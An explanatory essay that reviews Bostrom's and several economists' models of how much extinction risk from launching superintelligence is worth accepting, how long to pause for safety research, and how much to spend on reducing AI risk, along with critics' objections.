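Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he estimates that the average person has 40 years left. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. Someone who faced that risk every year would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

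If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general formula also allows for quality of life. If *m* is the proportion of people who die each year, and it stays constant, life expectancy is 1/*m*. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>0</sub> be mortality and quality of life without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> the same after a success. Not launching is worth *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>. Launching is better when

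*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>0</sub>).

This is the acceptable-risk threshold from the earlier examples, with good years of life as the unit of value.

| Life expectancy after a success | Life no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, AI adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because nobody finds a cure for ageing itself. If quality of life does not improve, the threshold is 1 − 40/60, or one in three.

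Bostrom admits that he picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. The exact number hardly matters, because any very long life expectancy gives a threshold close to 100%. A life expectancy of 400 years would still give 90%.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

The now-or-never model leaves out waiting until the technology is safer, which is the option most critics of AI companies favour. Bostrom adds this option, and assumes that each year safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion and 2.5% of people die.

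Suppose the risk is 10%, research cuts it by a tenth each year, and a successful launch gives each person 1,400 years of life. Waiting one more year lowers the risk to 9%, which adds an average of 14 years per person. People also live through the year itself, so the total gain is 15 years. But 2.5% of people die during the wait, and each of them loses a 90% chance of 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of about 31 years per person, which is more than the gain, so it is better to launch now.

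If the risk is 20%, a year's research brings it down to 18%. The gain is now 29 years per person and the loss is 28, so waiting is just worthwhile. The exact balance comes when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks, about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year. This gives a launch at about 19%.

In Binder's model, with nearly the same rate of safety progress, humanity waited until the risk was 1%. The two formulas are almost identical, but Binder uses the yearly chance that everyone dies, which was 0.1% in the earlier example, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that any given person dies, which is 25 times as high. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* had already reached the worrying conclusion that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than is good for humanity.

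The table shows how long Bostrom's model says to wait.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
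| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31. A reader of the forum version found the mistake, and the formula bears the reader out.)

The longest waits come when the risk is high and safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. Waits are shorter when progress is very fast, because the AI is soon safe enough to launch, and when it is very slow, because people die faster than the AI gets safer. With a risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, despite even odds of killing everyone, because waiting a year would cut the risk by only half a percentage point. Nobody has measured the real rate of progress, so nobody knows which row of the table applies.

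If people today calculate that they should wait three years to launch, people who repeat the calculation in three years' time will get a different answer. The risk will have fallen by then, but the level at which it is best to launch will be the same. This answers another reader's worry that each group would decide to wait another three years and the launch would never come.

### Impatience, better lives and enough years

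The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as one next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom tries discounting it by 3% a year. A year of life a decade from now then counts for about three-quarters as much as one today. The 1,400 years after a success shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years without superintelligence to 18. On Bostrom's formulas, the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to about 44%.

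He then supposes that life after a success would be twice as good as life now, which raises the threshold again and shortens the waits. Finally, he allows for the fact that extra years may be worth less to people who already have a lot of them. Ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390. He represents this with a risk aversion coefficient, gamma, which says how fast extra life-years lose value. A life containing *x* years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) is worth

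*x*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ).

If gamma is 0, every year is worth the same. Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from studies in health economics.

The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. Safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year throughout.

| Assumptions | Now-or-never threshold | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
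| Basic model | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| And life twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| And gamma of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The threshold varies a lot, but the waits differ by only a few years. The waits vary more when safety progress is slower. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the waits in the four rows are zero, 29 years, zero and 4.4 years.

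Discounting can favour a longer or shorter delay, depending on how much success would improve life. If success would make life longer but no better, an impatient person has less to gain from it and should wait longer. If it would also make life much better, an impatient person wants it sooner. With a starting risk of 50% and life twice as good after success, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

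There is also a limit to how much risk a bigger prize can justify. Even if life after a success were infinitely good, with 3% discounting and 10% yearly progress on safety it would be best to wait until the risk fell to about 34%. Once the prize is big enough, the best time to act depends on the chance of getting it, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls fast enough to outweigh deaths and discounting in the meantime. Enthusiasts therefore can't answer worries about safety just by describing a more wonderful future, even on a view that ignores future generations.

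Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. But a gamma of 0.26 isn't very substantial risk aversion. Someone with this gamma thinks that doubling the rest of their life would make it about 1.67 times as valuable, so they would accept a 40% chance of dying tonight in exchange for the doubling. Few people would do that. Bostrom himself says that few would accept a coin flip on the same terms, even with $10,000 added. Someone who would accept at most a 10% chance of dying has a gamma of about 0.85. With the other assumptions in the last row, their now-or-never threshold is about 18% instead of 61%.

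### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The timing of a delay may matter. Before anyone can build superintelligence, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what a superintelligent one will be like. Once developers have built one, but before they release it widely, researchers can test it, watch it under controlled conditions and perhaps get it to help. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that stage, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

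In one of his scenarios, developers could launch superintelligence today. The risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more.

The figures 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's table because they are the points at which he assumes that progress slows down. The model supports the general advice to pause while progress is fast and end the pause when it slows, but it doesn't establish an exact length, such as 1.3 years.

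He also lets the decision-maker speed up the earlier stage. In another scenario, developers would normally need ten years to reach superintelligence. If the risk starts at 50%, it is best to skip all ten and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is sensible if the burst of safety progress will come whenever the system does, but rushing could lose much of that progress if it depends on tools and expertise researchers would have built up during those ten years.

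It also depends on somebody being willing to stop when stopping is hardest. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this requires no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says any lead is currently a matter of months, which might allow the 3.6-month pause but not the 1.3-year one.

Safety tests make the plan more flexible. In this version of the model, the system's risk is unknown but equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, and researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced it by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing the test, so the tests usually catch a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a risk of 10% from one of 20%. The best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and keep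 working after failures.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the average wait. In the scenario where superintelligence is already available, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. When research in the five-year stage is twice as productive, they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests only help if the people in charge would hold back a system that failed.

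### Old and young

Averaging over eight billion people hides a serious conflict between their interests. By the basic formula, with safety progress of 10% a year, someone with five years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to about 65%, while someone with sixty years left should want to wait until it falls to about 13%. People who are sick or have miserable lives also have reason to accept more risk, because they have less to lose.

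Many philosophers think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because old, sick and poor people gain most from it and are least able to wait. He points out that, on average, people in poor countries have fewer years left than people in rich countries, even though they are younger. He doesn't calculate how much sooner the launch should be.

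The old are not obviously worse off than the young, since an 80-year-old has already had a long life. Bostrom replies with a case in which a single dose of a drug could let either a 10-year-old or a 20-year-old live to 50 instead of dying at 30. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim just from having lived less so far, and suggests comparing whole lifespans. This is plausible, but the two patients in his example have the same total lifespan. If an early launch goes wrong, a child might die at 10, while an 80-year-old who misses out on superintelligence might die at 85. Someone who cares most about those who end up worst off should be especially worried about the child, so prioritarianism could easily favour waiting.

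On the "full cup" view, living much beyond seventy adds little to a person's life. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best launch date significantly later. In the view's extreme form, years beyond seventy count for nothing. A 30-year-old can already expect to reach about seventy, so the extra 1,360 years or so add no value, and the acceptable risk falls almost to zero if quality of life doesn't improve. If life became twice as good, the acceptable risk would be about 50%.

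Bostrom rejects the view. He thinks it seems attractive because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, and superintelligence might restore people's youth. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life after seventy is worth a lot to the people living it, but it fits poorly with his assumption that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. People who would give up no more than one month in twelve for excellent health think it makes a year at most about 9% better. Superintelligence might improve life in other ways, but health is the benefit he describes in most detail.

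### What the models leave out

Bostrom says his models are incomplete. They exclude future generations, as well as considerations such as digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He told critics on the forum LessWrong that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as correct or as his overall view, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. The 97% figure means only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and he said it would be misleading to take it as showing that such a risk is acceptable.

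In the models, one person can also set the launch date at will. An actual attempt to slow AI down might fail or backfire. Research could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced suddenly when it ended. A temporary ban might become permanent, perhaps because the people in charge were always healthy enough to prefer a little more delay. One LessWrong commenter objected that many of these are examples of a failed pause, so they don't count against a successful one. That is true, but campaigners for a pause can't be sure it will succeed.

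### Wanting the world to go on

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the question Bostrom's paper chooses to ask. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which he argues that we should hurry but, when challenged, retreats to the more modest claim that hurrying would be best if only existing people counted. Häggström dreads what would happen if policymakers took Bostrom's paper literally.

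The accusation is partly fair. The paper states its assumptions early and repeats them, so nobody who reads it carefully should be misled. But it also says unconditionally that the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery, a sentence that Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, singled out. Häggström has a weaker case when he stresses that launching at a 95% risk is sometimes optimal in the model. This happens only when safety research is making no progress and a year in the distant future counts as much as this one. With 3% discounting and no progress, the optimal choice at that risk is never to launch.

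His more important objection is that the models count people's wellbeing and mostly ignore what they want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made the same point on LessWrong. People alive today want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. These are wishes of existing people, so someone who holds a person-affecting view can't dismiss them as the concerns of people who don't exist yet.

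Bostrom agreed that people care about their children and want the world to go on. He said that concern for one's children favours waiting but concern for one's elderly parents favours haste, so the two roughly cancel out. He thought the wish for the world to go on belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk. The first reply is reasonable within its limits, but the second isn't, because it moves a wish that living people have now into an analysis he hasn't done.

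Suppose we include the value of humanity's survival, and that it is worth as much to someone as the rest of their own life. We would then add that amount to both worlds in which humanity survives. In the basic model, the threshold falls only from 97% to 94%, because the 1,400 years far outweigh everything else. With 3% discounting, it falls from 44% to 28%.

A reader of Bostrom's post reran the basic model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The sacrifice isn't trivial, because about a quarter of the people now alive would die during those 11 years. But the result shows that the case for haste depends heavily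 on giving the future no weight.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, helps to explain why people might feel so differently about extinction and their own deaths. It points out that people who aren't purely selfish can partly insure themselves against their own mortality by having children. This doesn't work against extinction, because the children would die too. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone now alive will still die, but most will leave somebody behind.

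Habryka thinks the person-affecting stance is a terrible basis for a decision of this kind. He says that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on remote chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. "Remote" is a slight exaggeration, because the basic model requires at least a 3% chance of success. But under that model, a medieval king should have given everyone a potion with a 4% chance of making them all live for 1,400 years and a 96% chance of killing them all. Bostrom answered that governments already put their current citizens far ahead of future ones. That is true, but few voters would approve of a government that allowed humanity to end.

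Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, the now-or-never model approves of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% slightly more than 1,400 years each, just as it approves of a gamble with a slightly smaller than 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even a little about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors to carry on.

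Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that such deals are acceptable, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He added that killing people may be different from allowing technology to progress. The first two points are fair, but the third is much less convincing, because a company that launches a machine it expects to kill everyone is doing more than allowing technology to progress.

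### Would people get the extra years?

In the now-or-never model, the threshold rises above 33% only if superintelligence does more than add 20 years of ordinary life. The threshold also depends on who gets the extra years, which several commenters thought might go mainly to the rich. If one person in ten got the full 1,400 years and everyone else got the usual 40, the threshold would be 77%. If one in a hundred did, it would be 25%. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and practically no risk would be worth taking.

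Failure could also be worse than death. In the models, failure means everyone dies instantly, but one commenter feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 49%.

If people do gain the extra years of life, the benefit is large enough to strongly affect the results of other models too. The economist Charles Jones, whom Bostrom cites, finds that much more risk becomes tolerable once AI can reduce mortality.

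Yudkowsky and Soares, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, agree that superintelligence could be wonderful and that never building it would be a tragedy, but they argue that rushing would destroy the benefits. If humanity waits, people who are dying now will not be saved, but a misaligned superintelligence would kill them along with everyone else. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy and want humanity to take the time to build it properly.

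This is less of a disagreement with Bostrom's models than it seems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. At a 99% risk, the best choice in the now-or-never model is never to launch. In the basic waiting model, it is to wait about 16 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, or about 35 years if research cuts it by 1% a year. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably want to wait longer still, because the risk would be about 19% even after the 16-year wait. But their disagreement with Bostrom about launching today is mainly over how likely it is to kill everyone.

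They also argue that sick and dying people have better options. Doctors can develop gene therapies and cancer vaccines without superintelligence, and narrow AI, built for particular scientific tasks, can help them. For people who will die before the cures arrive, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend preserving the brain after death, in the hope that later medicine can revive them. (They add that nobody has asked the dying whether they want to endanger their families for a cure; whether even their consent would be enough is a further matter.)

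Such alternatives can lower the acceptable risk even if they are unlikely to work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ordinary medicine will give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Their life expectancy without superintelligence is then 312 years instead of 40, and the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 78%. For someone with only a year to live, a 10% chance that brain preservation works lowers the threshold from over 99.9% to about 90%.

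Bostrom considers what would happen if ordinary medicine made a breakthrough. In the scenario where superintelligence is already available and the risk starts at 50%, a cure for ageing lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to nearly 15 if people discount the future by 1.5% instead of 3%. He says that if people merely became confident that a cure was coming within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for fifty, since most of them could expect to live to see it. He told critics that current brain preservation techniques might already work, but that hardly anyone signs up and the social obstacles look formidable. He gives no estimate of how likely a medical breakthrough is, although this is one of the numbers that matter most to how long people now alive should be willing to wait.

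## What do economic models say about trading growth against extinction?

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's models comes from extra years of life, but many people also want superintelligence because they expect it to make everyone rich. Economists have a standard way to compare wealth with a risk of death, because governments face that choice when they decide how much to spend on safer roads. The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this method to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

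### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a benevolent social planner who decides for everyone and tries to maximise total wellbeing. The planner can switch on an AI that makes consumption (the goods and services people use) grow by 10% a year, compared with an average of about 2% for Americans over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone. Once the planner switches it off, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached. To simplify the calculation, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

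Let *g* be the yearly growth, δ the yearly risk, and *u*(*c*) the wellbeing a person gets from consumption *c*, with death counting as zero. Running the AI for one more year brings extra consumption *gc*, which is worth *gc* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the value of one more unit of consumption. It also brings a chance δ of losing *u*(*c*). The planner should therefore keep the AI running as long as

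*v*(*c*) < *g*/δ, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)).

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, meaning that people will pay roughly $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Jones takes average consumption to be about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6 in the United States today.

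With 10% growth and a 1% risk, *g*/δ is 10, and the planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If the risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

How long *v* takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on gamma, the risk aversion coefficient. Bostrom used gamma for extra years of life, but here it says how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses the formula

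*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ),

or *ū* + log *c* when gamma is 1, and picks the constant *ū* to make *v* equal 6 today. With a gamma of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. With a gamma of 2, the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*, where American consumption today is 1. Wellbeing is then 6 today and 6.5 if consumption doubles, and it can never go above 7.

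| Gamma | Consumption after the run | Length of the run | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 years | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 years | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 years | 2% |

With a gamma of 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance that everyone dies for the chance to make people 55 times as rich if they survive. (American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.) With a gamma of 2, the planner stops running the AI after four and a half years. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never runs the AI with any of these gammas. Jones says that his figures of 1% and 2% are "completely made up", so the table can't be used to decide how long to run a real AI. It does show that the planner's decision depends heavily on gamma and on small differences in the risk.

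### Why a richer society should gamble less

With a gamma of 2, the value of a year of life is *v* = 7*c* − 1, which is 6 for Americans today and 13 for a society twice as rich. Because 13 is above the cutoff of 10, the richer society should not run the AI at all, whereas today's Americans should run it for four and a half years, with the same growth and risk in both cases.

The next table extends the calculation to other levels of wealth. Its last column gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction in a single gamble on infinite consumption, if consumption would otherwise stay constant.

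| Consumption, compared with Americans today | Value of a year of life | Highest yearly risk at which to start the AI | Highest one-off risk for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 4% | 29% |
| The same | 6 | 1.7% | 14% |
| Twice | 13 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Five times | 34 | 0.3% | 3% |

In general terms, the argument is:

1. The richer people are, the less their lives would improve if they had more wealth.
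2. The better their lives are, the more they would lose by dying.
3. Human intelligence has already made many people rich by historical standards.
4. So the more it has achieved in this way, the less risk of extinction we should accept for the sake of more wealth.

This is a problem for the argument that past progress is a reason to gamble on more. Wealth can make life only so good here, and past progress has brought us closer to that limit, so there is less left to gain. The threshold would stay the same if the present world and the improved one had both doubled in value.

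There is a good objection to Premise 1, which Tom Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, credits to the economist Philip Trammell. People with unlimited wealth can probably live better today than they could a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, such as anaesthetics. If AI invented enough new things to raise the limit from 7 to 14, the one-off threshold for today's Americans would rise from 14% to 57%. So the argument works well against risking extinction for more of what rich people already have, but less well if AI would provide things that nobody can have now.

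Premise 3 is not true of everyone. Jones points out that poor people gain much more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to take risks for it. But his formula goes wrong for the very poor. With a gamma of 2, it assigns negative wellbeing to anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, about $5,700 a year, which implies that they would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less than that, and most seem glad to be alive. The formula is more useful for comparing rich societies with richer ones than for deciding what risks the poor should accept.

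### Is infinite wealth worth a 10% risk?

Jones also considers a single choice between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Adopting AI may kill everyone immediately. If it doesn't, consumption grows by 10% a year, or becomes infinite at once. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and mortality effectively adds another 1%.

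With a gamma of 2, the future is worth 325 units without AI and about 342 if AI raises growth to 10%. The highest acceptable risk of extinction is therefore 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. Infinite consumption would raise the value of success only to 350, and the acceptable risk to 7.1%. That 7.1% is half the 14% in the earlier table because ordinary growth would have provided much of the same benefit without AI.

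| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If gamma is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite wellbeing, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and thinks it is a reason to prefer a higher gamma. Some direct evidence also supports a higher gamma, since most estimates for individuals are above 1, according to Growiec and Prettner (2026) in *The Economics of p(doom)*. But they warn that people's preference for steady consumption over their lives isn't obviously a guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Also, no one has observed how people feel about consuming 55 times as much as Americans do now.

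### Why longer lives change the answer

If AI also halves mortality, so that people live to 200 on average, the threshold for a gamma of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Halving mortality alone, without any extra growth, would justify a risk of about 26%. Higher consumption can improve each year of life only up to a limit, but another year of life is worth about as much as the years people already have. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units", which is also why Bostrom's thresholds were so high.

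The size of this effect depends on the total view. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and the planner counts the additional people as a gain. Houlden shows that, in the extreme case, an AI that made the population grow by 1% a year would fully offset a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and the planner would never have a reason to switch it off.

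On the total view, the threshold would fall back to 4.9% if instead the Earth could support only a limited number of people and families had fewer children as lives got longer. The same number of people would then be alive at any time, so longer lives would add nothing in themselves. The threshold would stay high on a person-affecting view, because the extra years would still greatly benefit people now alive.

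If AI doesn't reduce mortality, the planner in this model becomes more cautious as they place more weight on the future. With a gamma of 2, when Jones cuts the discount rate from 1% to −0.45%, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the rate were so low that the planner barely discounted the future even after accounting for mortality, that threshold would approach zero. Ordinary growth will eventually make people nearly as well off as infinite consumption would, so a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction to get there sooner.

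But if AI halves mortality, the same cut in the discount rate raises the threshold from 30% to 91%. Mortality and the discount rate together come to 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so each unit of yearly wellbeing adds up to eleven times as much with AI. Jones argues that the constant birth rate isn't essential to his point. In a simpler example, a fixed number of people are born each year, and doubling their lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still large but much less than 91%. The difference comes from assuming that AI would make the population grow half a percentage point faster *forever*. After a thousand years, the population would be about 150 times as large as it would have been without AI.

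The 91% threshold also assumes that the only alternative is never adopting AI, since Jones's planner can't wait for a safer version. Jones says it may be best to delay while safety work can still reduce the risk.

### Growth and safety without AI

Jones's first model has no growth once the AI is off. Houlden adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. With 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with a gamma close to 1 runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, and the total chance of extinction falls from about 31% to about 14%. A planner with a gamma of 2 or 3 never starts it. The AI adds only eight percentage points to growth, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to improve anyway.

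He also lets the planner pause first. In one version, AI would bring 30% growth, and a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only if gamma is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best it increases the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, the small improvement in safety doesn't make up for the delay.

When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, he at first found that planners with a higher gamma shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, which had stopped at a local optimum, the best choice among similar ones, instead of searching for the best overall. After correcting it, he found that pauses are worthwhile in cases where he had ruled them out. This mistake is easy to make because a short pause can be worse than none while a long one is better than either,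 so showing that a six-month pause isn't worthwhile doesn't rule out a ten-year one.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious conclusion than Jones. In their model, AI takes over the running of the economy because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back growth. Consumption then grows by 30% a year instead of 1.75% if the AI's goals match human welfare, but everyone dies at once if they don't. With a gamma of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should go ahead only if the risk of extinction is below 0.28%. The threshold is 45% with a gamma of 1 and about 0.001% with a gamma of 2.

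In another scenario, AI is safe at first and becomes deadly later. With a gamma of 1.5, the planner would accept an AI certain to kill everyone only if this happened at least 196 years after it took over. With a gamma of 1, the minimum falls to 42 years. If the yearly risk keeps rising as people get richer, a planner with a gamma of 1.5 should never go ahead.

The threshold of 0.28% is so low mainly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set wellbeing at zero for someone who has just enough to survive, and their results fit only if people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's model. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would value a year of life at about $17 million, instead of $250,000 in Jones's model.

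It is more plausible that people today consume 16 times what they need to survive. A year of life would then be worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and the threshold would be about 16%. Growiec and Prettner say that with a realistic gamma the planner would avoid AI in nearly all scenarios unless it is "almost" completely safe. That conclusion depends on both a realistic gamma and their very high value of life.

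### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk can be below the threshold and still be worth reducing. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much they should pay to make it safer.

If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by limiting their economic activity. He grants that this may not have been the right amount, but it shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size.

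The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. In Jones's main case, there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the main case | Share of GDP to spend each year |
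|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Risk arrives in 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as today's | 29.5% |

Only the last row gives any weight to people who aren't alive yet. Counting even one more generation nearly doubles the figure.

Since nobody knows the right numbers, Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of simulations, and zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or the money would have achieved too little. In January 2026 Jones put the minimum for the United States at 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. Growiec and Prettner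 cite an estimate that the whole world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, which is less than 0.02% of Jones's minimum.

The weakest part of this calculation is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones had to guess. There may not be enough good researchers to use even 1% of GDP well. But most of the cost of Covid-19 was lost output rather than direct spending, and the same could be true of AI safety. If companies developed AI more slowly to test it properly, the lost growth would be part of the cost of safety.

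Growiec and Prettner get even larger figures. With a gamma of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because consumption in their model grows by 30% a year. People would start with an eighth of their current consumption and return to today's level in about seven years.

### Who gets the growth, and is stopping safe?

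It is useful to model a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing, but growth may not benefit everyone. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) describes an economy in which the owners of AI gain from it while ordinary households may lose. If households can't buy shares or insurance that would give them part of the gains, and they are risk-averse enough, they will pay to block AI even when the owners would gain more than the households would lose. They won't pay to block it if they can share the gains and blocking it is costly. So caution about AI may be partly due to how its gains are distributed, and governments could reduce that caution without making AI any safer.

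Real developers do not behave like the planner either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a planner with two rivals racing to launch. The planner takes into account that a catastrophe would ruin both rivals, while each rival considers only its own ruin, so the rivals launch too soon. Even if we knew how much risk humanity should accept, we could not use that to predict what companies will do.

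Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people will reject this, and Jones accepts that rejecting it could lower the thresholds.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that much of this literature assumes the world is perfectly safe if technology stands still, and so leaves out the background risk from existing technology such as nuclear weapons. New technology can make the world safer by providing solutions sooner and by making people richer, since richer people are willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

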